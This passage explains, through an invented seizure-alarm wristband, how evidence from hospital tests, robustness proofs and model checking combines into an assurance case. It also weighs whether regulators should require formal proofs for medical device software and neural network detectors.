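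The example here is an imaginary wristband for people with convulsive seizures, and all the figures are invented. A network classifies four-second windows of movement. After three positive windows in a row, the wristband sends an alarm to a unit beside the carer's bed, which sounds it. The manufacturer's main claim is that, while the patient is wearing the wristband, the bedside unit sounds within 30 seconds of the start of at least 90% of convulsions.

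| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wristband sends an alarm within 25 seconds in at least 93% of convulsions | Hospital test of the finished device: 145 of 150 convulsions, one per patient | Convulsions at home resemble those in hospital | Rare types, such as convulsions with little arm movement |
| Sensor noise of up to 2% of gravity in each measurement does not prevent detection | Robustness proofs for three successive windows in 110 of the 145 detected convulsions | Real noise stays within this limit | 35 convulsions without a complete proof, and all future ones |
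| The chip computes the same scores as the verified network | Exact match with a reference program on all recorded windows, and an hourly checksum | The recorded windows would reveal any difference | Memory faults between checks |
| Three positive windows always make the wristband send an alarm | Model checking of the alarm logic, including restarts | The model matches the code | Hardware faults that the model leaves out |
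| The bedside unit sounds within 5 seconds in at least 98% of cases | 990 of 1,000 test alarms in patients' homes | A convulsion does not weaken the radio signal | Unplugged units, and carers who do not wake up |
| False alarms average less than one a week | 300 in 3,000 nights at home, or 0.7 a week | Families accept this rate | Patients who stop wearing it after months of use |
| Sensitivity does not fall after sale | Regular review of signals, complaints and reported seizures | Families report missed seizures | Seizures that nobody sees |

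The manufacturer can now check the main claim, that the device gives a timely alarm for at least 90% of convulsions. The wristband missed 5 of 150 convulsions, so the true share it fails to detect in time could be as high as 6.9%, at 95% confidence. The bedside unit failed in 10 of 1,000 test alarms, so the true share it fails to sound in time could be as high as 1.7%, also at 95% confidence. Adding the two limits gives at most 8.6% of convulsions without a timely alarm, which meets the target. Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so confidence in the total is at least 90%.

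The margin is small and depends on the words "while the patient is wearing the wristband". If patients have it off during 5% of their convulsions, the share missed could reach 13%. An assessor should ask whether a claim that excludes those seizures is the one that matters to families.

The proofs in the table rule out particular failures that a test with 150 convulsions might never trigger, such as a restart just before the third positive window. They do not change the 8.6%. Without them, a manufacturer would have the same measured miss rate but less reason to believe that it will hold under unusual conditions. The test is still needed because the proofs do not provide a miss rate.

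### Should regulators require proofs?

Supporters of requiring proof can point to faults that testing easily misses, such as the one that model checking found in the pacemaker's mode switching. A design fault can also affect every device of the same model at once, whereas a worn component usually affects one patient. Manufacturers have little commercial reason to look for such faults by proof if their competitors can get clearance without it.

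Proofs are also becoming cheaper as automatic tools improve and AI coding agents take over some of the work, so the cost of specialists' time is a weaker objection than it was a few years ago.

Opponents argue that a requirement could still delay useful devices. Suppose that 10,000 patients would use a monitor and have 200 events a year between them, that the monitor detects 95% of these events, and that one in ten detections saves a life. A one-year delay would then result in 19 deaths that the monitor would have prevented. If the work on proofs raised the sensitivity to 96%, it would save an additional 0.2 lives a year and take 95 years to make up for the delay.

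The result changes if the proof prevents a shared fault. Suppose that, without the proof, there is a one-in-five chance of a fault that silences half of the devices for a year. Preventing that fault saves 1.9 lives on average. That justifies a one-month delay, which would lose 1.6 lives, but not a one-year delay. The calculation also assumes that the monitor saves lives. For a device like the Guardian, whose trial did not establish a benefit, a delay may lose far fewer lives.

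False confidence is a more serious objection for networks. A doctor who reads that a detector is "formally verified" may think it cannot miss a heart attack, even though the proof covers only tiny changes to recorded signals. A pass mark would make this worse. If a regulator demanded proofs for 80% of windows, a manufacturer could comply by choosing a very small δ. It could also use a network that is easier to verify but less accurate, like the sparse seizure networks in *VNN*, so the requirement could lead to more missed heart attacks or seizures.

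Regulators would also need staff who can judge whether a property is meaningful and a tool reliable, because a certificate from a faulty tool proves nothing.

The case for requiring proof is much stronger for alarm logic than for neural networks. Engineers can specify that logic exactly, mature tools can check it, and a fault in it can stop an alarm even when the detector works perfectly. Regulators could start with class C software that counts detections, runs timers and sends alarms. To give manufacturers a reason to use proofs, they could also accept them in place of some tests, as aviation authorities already do.

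For the network, requiring manufacturers to report robustness results would be safer than setting a pass mark. A manufacturer could state δ in physical units and give the number of recorded events for which a tool proved the property, refuted it or reached no verdict. It would report these results next to the measured miss rate so that readers do not confuse the two.
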